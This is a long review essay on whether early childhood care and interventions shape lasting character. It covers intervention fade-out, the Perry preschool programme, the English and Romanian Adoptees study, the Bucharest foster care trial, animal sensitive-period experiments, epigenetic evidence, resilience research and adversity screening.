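Perry's effect on IQ disappeared within a few years, which is typical. The shrinking or disappearance of an effect after a programme ends is called "fade-out". In *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020) conclude that fade-out is widespread, often occurs alongside lasting effects, and is not merely a result of how researchers measure skills.

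In a randomised trial, the comparison group shows what would have happened to the programme children without the programme. Once the two groups have the same average score on a skill, the programme children are no better at that skill than they would have been anyway. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) therefore object to the common description of fade-out as the other children catching up, which sounds harmless, in *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?*, an article in the magazine *Education Next*.

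One explanation for fade-out is that a programme changes a child's current skills but not whatever produced the earlier differences between children. Suppose two girls get the same maths score at five, but only the first has been through a special programme. The second girl probably had some other advantage, such as a quick memory or a father who likes puzzles, and she will still have it next year, whereas the first girl loses her extra help when the programme ends. BOLD's *Making early educational interventions last* describes a study in which such stable differences accounted for 72% of the fade-out.

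This may also explain why early care keeps predicting later outcomes in the cohort studies while the effects of programmes fade. Genes and the mother's education are correlated with early care and continue to influence the child, but a programme changes neither. The help itself may have only the fading effect that the revisionist model describes. The comparison isn't exact, because most of these programmes taught school skills and few tried to make mothers more sensitive for years.

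Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found that the effects of a preschool maths curriculum faded faster at trial sites where children learned more in the following year. If early gains faded because poor schools failed to build on them, as is often suggested, the effects should have lasted longer at those sites. A likely reason for the faster fading is that good teaching gives the comparison children the same skills a little later. Larger effects at the end of the programme strongly predicted larger effects a year later.

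Fade-out matters for character because it affects social and emotional skills as well as cognitive ones. Hart, Bailey and colleagues, in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, found that effects on both kinds of skill faded across 86 randomised trials with 56,662 participants, from infants to teenagers. Heckman's account of Perry had encouraged the hope that social and emotional gains would last when IQ gains did not. Smaller initial effects persisted better than larger ones, and programmes usually had smaller initial effects on social and emotional skills, so gains in those skills could appear more durable than they were.

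An earlier, more hopeful review by Taylor, Oberle and colleagues (2017) pooled 82 school programmes that taught social and emotional skills to 97,406 pupils. At follow-ups between six months and eighteen years later, the pupils still did significantly better than comparison groups. An effect can shrink a lot and remain statistically significant in a sample that large, so the two reviews don't necessarily conflict. The pupils were eleven on average, so any lasting benefit is evidence that character can change well after the early years.

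### Effects that seem to return in adulthood

The Perry programme's IQ gain had disappeared by about age eight, but its participants had fewer arrests than the control group by age forty. Some researchers therefore think that early programmes have effects that tests miss and that appear only in adulthood.

The Perry findings have held up better under some checks than others. The researchers compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes chance differences more likely. Michael Anderson corrected for this in 2008, using data from Perry, Abecedarian and a third project, and found substantial long-term benefits for girls but no significant ones for boys. Heckman and his colleagues used different methods in 2010 and concluded that Perry had helped both. They also allowed for flaws in the randomisation, since the project had moved some children of working mothers out of the programme group.

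Like the small attachment studies, Perry could detect only large effects. With 123 children, an average difference had to be at least about .35 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the significant differences it found may overestimate the true effects.

Pooled evidence suggests that typical effects on adults are far smaller. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, estimates them at about .04 standard deviations, with a range from .00 to .09. At .04, about 52 in 100 programme participants would do better than the typical non-participant. Perry was more intensive than most programmes, so its true effect may well be larger.

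The adult effects in the meta-analysis were about as large as the childhood effects after those had faded. A small benefit may therefore have lasted throughout, too weak for most trials to detect in any single year, rather than disappearing and returning. The meta-analysis also found that a programme's initial effect on children's skills only weakly predicted how much it helped them as adults.

Larger trials of preschool have given conflicting results. Boston allocated places in its public preschools by lottery between 1997 and 2003. A study of more than 4,000 applicants found that preschool had no lasting effect on test scores, but it raised the share who went straight to college by 8 percentage points and reduced disciplinary problems in high school. In Tennessee, where preschools with too many applicants also admitted children at random, those who got a place had lower test scores by sixth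 grade and more disciplinary problems than those who did not. The Boston result makes it hard to attribute delayed benefits to chance in small samples, but the Tennessee result shows that an early programme can also do harm.

It is still unclear how a programme could help adults after its effects on tests have mostly faded. In her doctoral thesis, Hart considers it unlikely that lasting social and emotional skills are the reason, because the effects on those skills fade too. She found some support for a theory that skills affect one another in a large network. A child who reads slightly better may follow maths lessons more easily and get into less trouble in class, and these gains may lead to others. The difference on any single test would be small, but many small differences together could affect whether someone finishes school or gets arrested.

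## Severe deprivation and sensitive periods

Researchers have learned more about the effects of very bad early care from children who left Romanian orphanages for family homes than from programmes for young children, most of which change children's lives too little to show such effects. Two studies that followed such children into their twenties found damage that years of good care did not fully repair, but they could not cleanly separate the effect of the child's age from the effect of how long the deprivation lasted. Most of the damage affected attention, intelligence and behaviour with strangers rather than moral character.

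### Ducklings and kittens

A sensitive period is a stage of development when an experience has a larger or longer-lasting effect than it would later. A critical period is the extreme case, in which the experience has no effect after the period ends.

Newly hatched ducklings and goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, normally their mother, and afterwards prefer it to anything else. Biologists call this imprinting, and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s by getting goslings to follow him. Ducklings imprint most readily within about a day of hatching, and a few days later most flee from unfamiliar objects.

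In *Early Experience and Later Behaviour*, the biologist Patrick Bateson (2017) argues that a sensitive period can end because the animal becomes reluctant to learn rather than unable to. A duckling that knows its mother avoids strangers, so it never has the experience that might change its preference. If something overcomes this reluctance, an older animal may learn again. The effects of early experience can therefore be reversible even when they are hard to undo in ordinary life.

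Vision in cats seems closer to having a true critical period. Hubel and Wiesel blinded kittens in one eye by keeping it shut, and they also tested the effect of closing the eye at different ages. Closing it for three or four days in the fourth or fifth week of life sharply reduced the number of brain cells that responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect, so the amount of deprivation can't explain the difference.

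Yet even this period can reopen. Bateson describes an experiment in which researchers infused noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases under stress, into one side of the visual cortex of older cats and then covered one eye. Cells on the treated side came to respond to only one eye, as they would have in a kitten, while cells on the untreated side did not change. Bateson suspects that extreme stress can also loosen settled habits and loyalties in adults, but his evidence is mostly anecdotal. One example is a wild sheep that followed people around for the rest of her life after they had helped her through a difficult birth.

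He also warns that a sensitive period for one kind of experience is not evidence of a sensitive period for another. The findings about kittens' eyes therefore can't show when children learn to trust people or control their tempers.

### Separating age from amount

To show that timing matters, researchers have to compare the same amount of an experience at different ages. This is difficult with children in institutions. Consider three invented children:

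| Child | Enters institution | Leaves institution | Time there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | At birth | At 12 months | 12 months |
| Ion | At birth | At 24 months | 24 months |
| Maria | At 12 months | At 24 months | 12 months |

If Ion does worse than Ana, the reason could be that he spent twice as long in the institution or that he was older when he left. Comparing Ana with Maria would be a fair test of timing, because they spent equally long there at different ages.

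When every child enters the institution at birth, the effect of time spent there cannot be separated from the effect of age at leaving. Suppose each month in the institution lowers a score by p points, and each month of age at leaving lowers it by a further q. For these children, age at leaving equals months in the institution, so each month lowers the score by p + q, and collecting more data from such children would not separate p from q.

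*The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* (2024) reports a comparison like the one between Ana and Maria, using children who had entered institutions at different ages and controlling for their current age and length of stay. Age at entry was not significantly related to the children's working memory or to their ability to hold back a response. This held whether the researchers divided the children at 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. The result counts against a large effect of timing on these two skills, but the study could have missed a smaller one. Children who enter late have also lived somewhere else first, and some of those homes may have been nearly as bad as the institution.

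### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania until December 1989, tried to force up the birth rate in a very poor country, and parents abandoned many children to state institutions. These children had too little food, poor hygiene, almost no individual care and little to do. After the regime fell, British families adopted some of them.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study enrolled 165 children who had come to Britain between 1990 and 1992, when they were between two weeks and 43 months old. It compared them with 52 children born and adopted in Britain who had not suffered deprivation. Researchers assessed everyone at ages 6, 11 and 15. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports a further assessment of about three-quarters of the original participants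 at ages 22 to 25.

The study avoids a common problem in adoption research, which is that families may choose the healthiest children. *Do natural experiments have an important future* (2019) points out that the children had entered the institutions very early and almost none left before the regime fell. How long a child stayed therefore depended mainly on when she was born. The adoptive families were mostly well-off and stable, and only one adoption broke down.

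The researchers divided the Romanian children into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who had never been in one, and 98 who had spent longer. At most ages and on most measures, the first group did about as well as the British adoptees. The second group had a mixture of problems that developed differently over time.

| Problem | In children with more than six months in an institution |
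|---|---|
| Autism symptoms | More common at 6 and still more common in adulthood |
| Disinhibited social engagement (being too friendly or intrusive with strangers) | More common at 6 and still more common in adulthood |
| Inattention and overactivity | More common at 6 and still more common in adulthood |
| Cognitive impairment (an IQ below 80) | Much more common at 6 and 11, but not in adulthood |
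| Emotional problems | No more common at 6, but three to four times as common in adulthood |
| Conduct problems (dishonesty, fighting, defiance) | No more common at 6; more common in adulthood according to parents, but not according to the adoptees |

The autism symptoms largely persisted, which surprised the researchers. They had called the condition "quasi-autism" partly because it seemed to be fading when the children were young. The recovery in IQ is just as striking, since it continued for many years after adoption. The rise in emotional problems is harder to explain. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues suggest that years of difficulty with attention and friendships may have made these young adults anxious or depressed, or that early deprivation left a vulnerability that appeared only under later stress.

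Individual outcomes varied widely. Of the adults who had spent more than six months in an institution, 15 (21%) had shown none of these problems at any assessment, while 18 (25%) had shown at least one at every assessment. In young adulthood, 36% of the group were unemployed, compared with 14% of the British adoptees, and 43% had used mental health services since the age of fifteen, compared with 10%.

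These results are strong evidence that severe deprivation causes lasting harm. The long-deprived children were more often girls and had lower birth weights than the British adoptees, but controlling for these differences didn't change the results. The researchers also found no differences between the two Romanian groups in the few genes they tested. The study may even underestimate the harm, if the children who survived longest in the institutions were the hardiest.

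The study can't show that the harm depends on age, as the researchers acknowledge. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* (2016), which used the same sample, gives the average age at entry as about ten days, so nearly all the children were like Ana and Ion. Earlier analyses had found that risk jumped among children who stayed between six and twelve months. That could mean that a sensitive period begins at about six months, when Bowlby thought a child starts to need a continuous bond. It could equally mean that children of any age can withstand six months of such treatment but not twelve.

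### Whether professional help made a difference

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues concluded that the long-term effects of deprivation seem "insusceptible to years of nurturance and support in adoptive families". A newer analysis of the same cohort, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for hope. Romanian adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special help at school by age eleven tended to improve more than the others between eleven and their early twenties in autism symptoms, attention, behaviour with strangers and IQ. The standardised associations were between .19 and .34 after controlling for length of deprivation and other factors.

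I suspect that part of this is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad scores to move back towards the average. The children with the worst symptoms were the most likely to get help. Among those with more autism symptoms at eleven, 40% had received therapy, compared with 14% of the rest. Their scores would probably have improved more than the other children's even if therapy did nothing.

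The main models did not control for how severe these symptoms were at eleven. When the researchers analysed adult mental health, they did control for earlier emotional problems, and they found no link with professional help. They also analysed the children with more autism symptoms separately and found that help was associated with improvement. This weakens the objection, although severity varied within that group too. Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues say that an observational study can't prove that the help worked.

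### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. It began in 2000 with the encouragement of Romania's child protection authorities, and enrolled 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions. Researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

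Leaving children in institutions for research raises an ethical objection. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) reply in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* that government foster care in Bucharest then consisted of about one family, so the comparison children received the care they would have received anyway. The team recruited and paid for 56 foster families. It let the Romanian authorities decide where children lived after that, and they moved many of the comparison children into families as foster care spread. By age eighteen, all but 13 of the comparison children had lived in a family. The trial therefore compares children placed with a family at about age two with children most of whom joined one later.

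*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combined the results from 30 months to 18 years.

| Outcome | Average effect of foster care, in standard deviations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | .39 higher | .16 to .63 |
| Physical growth | .28 higher | .07 to .48 |
| Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking or accepting comfort) | .61 lower | .39 to .81 |
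| Disinhibited behaviour with strangers | .35 lower | .15 to .56 |
| Anxiety and low mood | .22 lower | .03 to .42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | .15 lower (not significant) | .32 lower to .05 higher |
| Attention problems | .05 lower (not significant) | .24 lower to .15 higher |

The effects mostly stayed the same size as the children grew up, unlike those of most preschool programmes. One reason may be that a preschool programme ends, while a foster family can care for a child for years. The foster children often had better care at five and ten as well as at two, so the persistence of the effects doesn't show that care at two has an especially lasting influence.

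The children placed in foster care did not catch up with those who had always lived with their families. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, found that at eighteen the foster care group had an average IQ of 73 and the care-as-usual group 65. Young people from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. Deprivation may not explain that whole gap. Nelson and colleagues report that the institutionalised children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, and researchers could not control for their parents' genes or education.

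In Britain, by contrast, the long-deprived adoptees no longer had an unusually high rate of cognitive impairment as adults. They had generally left the institutions earlier, and their new families were well-off and permanent. In Bucharest, more than half of the foster children had left their original foster family by age 16 to 18. The British study also counted only how many people scored below 80, which can hide smaller differences. Because the studies differed in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them what helped the British adoptees.

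### Age at placement in Bucharest

The Bucharest team hoped to find out whether children recover better if they reach a family sooner. Their early results suggested that they do.

| Group | Average score at 42 months | Average score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care before 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| Foster care at 18 to 24 months | 89 | 87 |
| Foster care at 24 to 30 months | 80 | 78 |
| Foster care after 30 months | 80 | 72 |
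| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77 | 73 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 |

Nelson and colleagues took this as a sign of a possible sensitive period for intelligence. The groups were small, from 8 to 22 foster children each, and the data do not show a particular age at which the period ends. When the team divided the foster children at 20, 22, 24, 26 or 28 months, the younger group did better at 42 months for every cutoff. A year later the differences were smaller, and only those for the 24- and 26-month cutoffs came close to significance.

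The advantage of early placement kept shrinking. For IQ, growth and brain activity combined, the standardised association with age at placement was −.23 at 42 months, −.18 at eight years and −.09 at sixteen, when it was no longer significant. Age at placement was related to psychological problems only in early childhood. Its link with IQ, considered separately, may have lasted. At eighteen, each month's delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, or about ten points for a year's delay, but the margin of error for a year's delay runs from roughly zero to twenty points.

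Time in the new home may explain much of this pattern. At 42 months, a child who had moved at 12 months had spent two and a half years with her foster family, while a child who had moved at 30 months had spent only one. By age 16, they could have spent 15 and 13.5 years there, respectively. If recovery takes time, a child who moved later would look worse at first and then catch up, even without a sensitive period.

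Other evidence favours early placement more clearly. Wade, Parsons and colleagues (2022), in *The Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, report that at age twelve foster children had a normal bodily response to a stressful task, especially if they had moved before they were two, while children assigned to care as usual had a blunted response. They see this as strong evidence of a sensitive period. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* (2023) notes that disinhibited behaviour also fell more after earlier placement. However, only assignment to foster care was random, not the age of placement. Because these children too had entered institutions at or soon after birth, a later move always meant a longer stay.

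All the foster children had moved by 33 months, so the trial can't show how a child who moved at age six or ten would have done. The fading link with age therefore doesn't mean that it is safe to wait.

Later experience also mattered. At sixteen, young people who were still with their original foster family had fewer psychological problems (by a quarter of a standard deviation) than those who had left, and did better on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. The two groups had been similar before the trial began. But a foster family may be more likely to give up on a child who has become difficult, so some of the difference may have led to the moves rather than resulted from them.

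The newest results are mixed. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, describes a study in which the foster care group coped better with everyday life sixteen years after the trial began, apparently in part because of better caregiving. Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, found that at about 22 the foster care group had a higher average body mass index and larger waists than the care-as-usual group, so an intervention that helped their minds may have done some harm to their physical health.

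### How much of this concerns character

Bowlby predicted in 1951 that children without a mother's care in these years would grow up psychopathic or "affectionless". The adoptees in Britain give little support to this prediction. Their typical social problem was being too friendly with strangers. In early adulthood, 68% of those who had spent more than six months in an institution described a good relationship with their adoptive parents, compared with 50% of the British adoptees. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what Bowlby predicted.

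Conduct problems, which include dishonesty, are the closest the British study came to measuring moral character. By early adulthood, parents reported more conduct problems in the long-deprived group than in the British adoptees, but the two groups' own reports did not differ. Parents may notice behaviour that their children won't admit to. They may also mistake impulsiveness or social clumsiness for defiance.

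The Bucharest result closest to character concerns self-control in social situations, such as resisting pressure from friends. Parents, other caregivers and teachers rated it from age eight to sixteen. At eight, the foster care and care-as-usual groups did not differ. By sixteen, the foster care group had much better self-control and matched young people who had never lived in an institution. Foster care's effect on aggression and rule-breaking also appeared only in adolescence, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024) reports a similar benefit for irritability.

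Others' ratings of self-control recovered in the foster care group, but executive function, which seems to underlie self-control, showed no general recovery on tests between the ages of eight and sixteen. Executive function includes holding information in mind and stopping an automatic response. Wade and colleagues suggest that the teenagers had learned other ways to manage their behaviour around people. If so, a cognitive weakness can last without causing a lasting weakness of character. Foster parents may also have rated their children generously, although teachers supplied some of the ratings.

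Neither study reports results directly about kindness, fairness or courage. Inattention probably makes it harder to be reliable, and an unusual way of talking to people may hide how considerate someone is, but neither is a moral failing. The most persistent effects of severe deprivation are therefore not on character in the sense of honesty or concern for others.

### Harlow's monkeys and Meaney's rats

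Animal experiments can separate the effect of age at deprivation from the effect of the amount of deprivation, because researchers decide when it starts and stops. In the 1950s and 1960s the American psychologist Harry Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave some of them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire mother gave milk, so their attachment was not simply a response to food.

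Harlow and his colleagues also raised monkeys in total isolation. After three months alone, the infants were distressed but recovered well in the company of other monkeys. Those isolated for their first six months rocked, clutched themselves and could not play or mate normally. Monkeys isolated only for their second six months were much less impaired socially, though they tended to be aggressive. The two six-month groups spent the same amount of time in isolation but at different ages, so the difference between them is evidence of a sensitive period for social behaviour in monkeys.

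The damage was not permanent, however. Harlow had thought it might be, because isolated monkeys did not improve when he put them with others their own age, who attacked them. In 1972 he and Stephen Suomi reported pairing four isolated males with normal females about three months younger. These females clung to the males instead of attacking them, and within about six months the males' behaviour was close to normal. This fits Bateson's view that an early effect can look irreversible because nobody has found the later experience that would reverse it.

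The neuroscientist Michael Meaney and his colleagues studied a much milder difference in early care, in rats. Some mothers lick and groom their pups far more than others in the first week after birth. Pups that get more of this care grow up less fearful, and their stress hormones return to normal sooner after a fright. When the researchers swapped pups between mothers soon after birth, the pups grew up to resemble the mothers that raised them, so genes alone could not explain the difference.

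In 2004 the team proposed a mechanism involving methyl groups, small chemical tags that cells can attach to DNA. These tags usually make a gene less active without changing its sequence. Pups that received little licking had more methyl groups on a gene for a receptor that helps turn off the stress response. They made fewer of these receptors in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and stress, so their stress response lasted longer. The difference in methyl groups arose in the first week of life and persisted into adulthood.

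This is the model for many claims that parenting leaves epigenetic marks on a child. Yet in the same experiment, when the researchers infused a drug into the brains of adult rats, the differences in methylation and in the stress response disappeared. Two years earlier, Meaney and his colleagues had found that rats separated from their mothers in infancy had normal stress responses after living in large, interesting cages around puberty.

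### Epigenetic evidence in people

The equivalent human evidence is weak. In 2009 Patrick McGowan, Meaney and their colleagues examined brain tissue from 36 dead people. Twelve had been abused as children and had killed themselves, 12 had killed themselves but had no history of childhood abuse, and 12 had died in other ways. The same receptor gene had more methylation in the first group than in the other two. This matches the rat result, but the groups were small, and people who have suffered abuse may differ from others in their genes, drug use and illnesses.

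Researchers can't take brain tissue from living children, so they usually measure methylation in blood or in cells from the mouth, where the pattern may differ from the brain's. The 2016 study of the Romanian adoptees has an unusually good design, because the children's birth dates largely determined how long they were deprived. It compared 49 participants and found more methylation after severe deprivation near the start of a gene called CYP2E1, which makes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol and other chemicals. The rat experiments involved a different gene, for a stress receptor, so the result doesn't confirm Meaney's account. It also needs repeating with more people.

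A much larger test failed to support the account. In 2018 Sarah Marzi and her colleagues measured methylation in the blood of more than 1,600 eighteen-year-olds from the British twin cohort that Wertz and her colleagues used to study affection. Bullying, abuse and other victimisation did not have the predicted links with methylation on the stress receptor gene or on five other genes from earlier work. Marzi's team found some links elsewhere in the genome, but these largely reflected smoking, which strongly affects methylation and is more common among people who had hard childhoods.

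Blood samples might not show a change that occurs only in the brain, so the rat mechanism could still operate in people. But nobody has yet shown that ordinary differences in parenting change a child's character by changing methylation. Even that finding would not be evidence that the effect is permanent, since the drug experiment in rats shows that methylation changes need not last.

### From extreme deprivation to ordinary care

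Sonuga-Barke told King's College London (2017) that the findings from Romania may be relevant to the many children around the world who still suffer abuse or neglect. This extension is reasonable, though neglect in a family is rarely as complete as it was in the Romanian institutions. It is a much larger step to conclude that a slightly more attentive mother will raise a noticeably better adult.

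The reason is that the institutions lacked things almost every home provides. Nelson and colleagues argue that a developing brain needs an "expectable" environment, which includes light, language and adults who respond. If harm begins only when these are missing, differences between ordinary homes may not matter, just as extra vitamin C does not help prevent scurvy in someone who already gets enough. Bruer made the same point about the kittens.

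The children who left within six months are the best evidence on this question. They started life in far worse conditions than those in almost any British home, yet on most measures they did about as well as the British adoptees. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that modest differences in care during the first few months shape people for life. But the adult comparison included only 50 Romanian and 39 British adoptees, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. In the Romanian group, 23% had used mental health services after age fifteen, compared with 10% of the British adoptees. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

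Alternatively, care might matter at every level, not just below some threshold. Even then, the effects of extreme deprivation would imply that differences in ordinary care have only modest effects. Suppose care in the institutions was five standard deviations worse than in an average home and lowered some trait by one standard deviation. If the relationship is linear, a difference in care of one standard deviation between ordinary homes would change the trait by a fifth of a standard deviation. That is close to the correlation of .17 between early sensitivity and social competence in the Minnesota cohort, before adjusting for genes or the mother's education.

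The Romanian studies mainly compare terrible care with good care and include little in between, so they can't show whether outcomes improve steadily as care improves or level off at some point. Estimating the effect of care in ordinary families requires studying those families. The best estimates come from identical twins whose mothers felt differently about them, and they are small.

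## Resilience and change later in life

The Romanian adoptees' recovery in IQ is evidence that some effects of a bad start in life can be undone, and studies of people who grew up with poverty, abuse or neglect provide more. Many troubled teenagers become stable adults, and trials show that therapy can change personality well after childhood. Yet maltreated children still do worse on average, and some effects may stay hidden until life becomes difficult again.

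### Who counts as resilient

Resilience means doing well, by a stated measure, after serious adversity, which is not the same as recovery. Someone who never had problems after a hard childhood may have escaped harm altogether, so their success can't show that harm is reversible. A person who was in serious trouble at sixteen and is doing well at forty is better evidence of that.

In 2001 the American psychologist Ann Masten argued that resilience is common, whereas early writers had sometimes described resilient children as invulnerable, as though they had a rare gift. She said resilience comes from "ordinary magic", by which she meant things most children have, such as a caring adult, a healthy brain and a wish to get good at things. In her view, the greatest danger is adversity that damages these protections.

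How common resilience is depends on the standard researchers set for it. Suppose maltreatment lowers people's scores on a measure of adult functioning by half a standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve. The table shows what share of people would count as doing well under three standards, where "average" means the average of people who were not maltreated.

| Standard for doing well | Maltreated | Not maltreated |
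|---|---|---|
| At least average | 31% | 50% |
| No more than 1 standard deviation below average | 69% | 84% |
| No more than 1.5 standard deviations below average | 84% | 93% |

The harm is the same in every row, but one researcher could report that most maltreated people are resilient and another that most are not.

The share of people who count as resilient falls as researchers measure more outcomes. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar have challenged the claim that most people are resilient after a major loss. In 2016 they relaxed some of the statistical assumptions in earlier analyses of a German survey that others had used to support the claim, and found that far fewer people counted as resilient. A year later they studied 421 Australians who had lost a husband or wife. They found that 66% were resilient when judged by life satisfaction and 19% when judged by negative feelings, but only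 8% were resilient on all five measures.

The same problem affects research on childhood. In 2001 Jean McGloin and Cathy Widom assessed Americans whose childhood abuse or neglect had come before a court. They counted people as resilient if they were doing well in at least six of eight areas, including work, education, mental health and staying out of trouble with the police. Only 22% met this standard, but only about 40% of a comparison group did. Many of the abused or neglected people who failed it would therefore probably have failed it after a better childhood too.

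### The children of Kauai

The best-known study of resilience followed all 698 babies born in 1955 on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. In *Risk, resilience, and recovery*, Werner (1993) summarises what she and the psychologist Ruth Smith found up to age 32. They classed 201 of the children as high-risk. These children were born into poverty, had complications around birth, and lived with constant family conflict or an alcoholic or mentally ill parent.

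About two-thirds of the high-risk children developed serious learning or behaviour problems by age ten, or had a delinquency record, mental health problems or a teenage pregnancy by eighteen. The other 72 had no serious problems at either age. They did well at school and at home, and Werner describes them as competent, confident and caring.

Their success lasted. The researchers traced 88% of the 72 at age 32, and all but two had done as well in education and work as people from more secure homes. Werner (2005), in *Resilience and Recovery*, adds that at 40 none of them was unemployed, in trouble with the law or dependent on social services. However, at 32, 55% of the men and 41% of the women reported stress-related health problems, such as migraines and backaches. Many kept their distance from their parents and siblings, and some were aloof with other people too.

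These 72 people show that a bad start doesn't doom a child, but because they never developed the usual problems, they provide little evidence about whether its effects can be reversed. The teenagers who did get into difficulty provide more.

| Problem by age 18 | Situation in the early thirties |
|---|---|
| Delinquency record (103 people) | Three-quarters of the men and 90% of the women had avoided arrest as adults |
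| Serious mental health problems (70) | Only a minority still needed mental health services |
| Teenage motherhood (28) | 60% had continued their education beyond high school, and all but two had jobs |

By forty, most of the troubled teenagers who were still alive had stable marriages and jobs and no serious problems. Women had recovered more often than men. Shy or unconfident teenagers had better prospects than those who had often behaved antisocially, which suggests that the problems closest to moral character were among the hardest to overcome.

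Werner traces many of these recoveries to turning points after high school. Some people went to community college or learned a trade in the armed forces. Others married a stable partner, often after a hasty first marriage had failed, or joined a religious community. A few rethought their lives after an illness or accident that nearly killed them. Psychotherapy helped only about 5%, and most people rated professionals well below spouses and friends as a source of help.

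It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the turning points caused. Most teenage offenders stop offending as they grow up, with or without a good marriage. The people who took these opportunities were also more sociable and better at reading and problem-solving than those who did not, and they had received warmer care in infancy. A man who is already becoming more reliable is more likely to stay in college or find a stable partner.

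The Kauai study also gives some support to the view that early care is important. Werner reports that all the resilient children had formed a close bond with at least one caregiver, often a grandparent or an older sibling, who gave them plenty of attention as infants. The children were high-risk because of poverty, difficult births and troubled families, but many of them may still have had good early care. The study is therefore much better evidence that people can overcome a hard childhood than that they can overcome having no loving care as a baby.

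The average harm was also large. At age 32, about 18% of the whole cohort had at least two serious difficulties, such as a criminal record and chronic mental health problems. Two-thirds of these troubled adults came from the high-risk group, about 30% of the children. If the researchers traced both groups equally well, about 40% of the high-risk children became troubled adults, compared with about 9% of the rest.

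*Insights into child abuse and neglect* reports that 40% of the mothers in the Minnesota study who said they had been maltreated as children maltreated their own, and another 30% gave care that worried the researchers. Mothers who broke the pattern were more likely to have had support from a non-abusive adult in childhood, at least six months of therapy, or a supportive relationship as an adult.

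### What an adversity score can predict

Some doctors now screen patients by counting the kinds of adversity they experienced as children. The usual questionnaire covers ten, including abuse, neglect, domestic violence, and a parent's addiction or imprisonment. A score of four or more typically marks a patient as high-risk. California encourages this kind of screening for children and adults.

*Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health* (Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues, 2021) tested adversity scores in two cohorts, the British twins and the Dunedin children. Among the twins, 56% of those who had experienced at least four kinds of adversity by age twelve had a mental health problem at eighteen, compared with 33% of those who had experienced none. Each additional kind of adversity was associated with a 14% higher risk, or 10% after the researchers controlled for sex, family disadvantage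 and earlier health problems.

That is a substantial difference between groups, but the scores were poor at identifying which children would have problems. If a researcher randomly picked one eighteen-year-old with a mental health problem and one without, the one with the problem would have the higher adversity score 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 58% figure is called the area under the curve. In Dunedin, childhood scores did no better at predicting mental health at 45, while scores based on what people remembered at 38 reached 63%.

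Among the British twins, 146 of the 259 with high adversity scores had a mental health problem at eighteen, as did 216 of the 659 with a score of zero. Screening misses so many people because more of the eighteen-year-olds with problems came from the group with no recorded adversity than from the group with the most.

*Is ACE screening doing more harm than good?* (Meehan, Lewis and Danese, 2026) advises against widespread screening in its present form. One reason is that very different childhoods can get the same ACE score. A child who has suffered physical, sexual and emotional abuse and neglect scores four, the same as a child whose parents divorced and who lived with mental illness, drug use and imprisonment in the family. The score also leaves out when the adversity happened, how long it lasted, and whether anyone helped the child.

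The score predicts poorly partly because it is crude, so a better measure of adversity might predict individual outcomes more accurately. The results are still evidence against the idea that a bad childhood determines how someone turns out. They are weaker evidence about infancy, because the scores covered the whole period up to age twelve in Britain and fifteen in Dunedin.

### The harm that remains on average

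Maltreated children differ from others in their genes, family income and much else, so the raw gap in mental health overstates the effect of maltreatment itself. In *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems*, Baldwin, Wang and colleagues (2023) pooled 34 studies, with 54,646 participants in total, that accounted for these differences by comparing twins or siblings, following changes within the same person, or using similar methods.

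Maltreated people had worse mental health by .56 standard deviations without these controls and by .31 with them (margin of error .24 to .37). The estimates were similar across methods and most kinds of problem, including depression, drug abuse and conduct problems.

An effect of .31 standard deviations matters a great deal across a population. If a disorder affects the 10% of people with the most severe symptoms, a shift of that size would raise the rate among maltreated people to about 17%. As in the twin study of mothers' affection, measurement error may make the estimate too low, and unrecorded differences between twins may make it too high.

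### Court records and adult memories

How adults remember maltreatment may matter more for their mental health than whether a court recorded it. Andrea Danese and Cathy Widom studied this in 1,196 adults from the American Midwest, some of whom had been the subject of court cases about abuse or neglect between 1967 and 1971. At an average age of about 29, participants described their childhoods and had a psychiatric assessment. King's College London's *Personal accounts of childhood maltreatment matter more for mental health* (2020) summarizes the results.

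| Court record of maltreatment | Reported maltreatment as an adult | Risk of a psychiatric disorder, compared with people who had neither |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35% higher |
| No | Yes | 29% higher |
| Yes | No | No higher |

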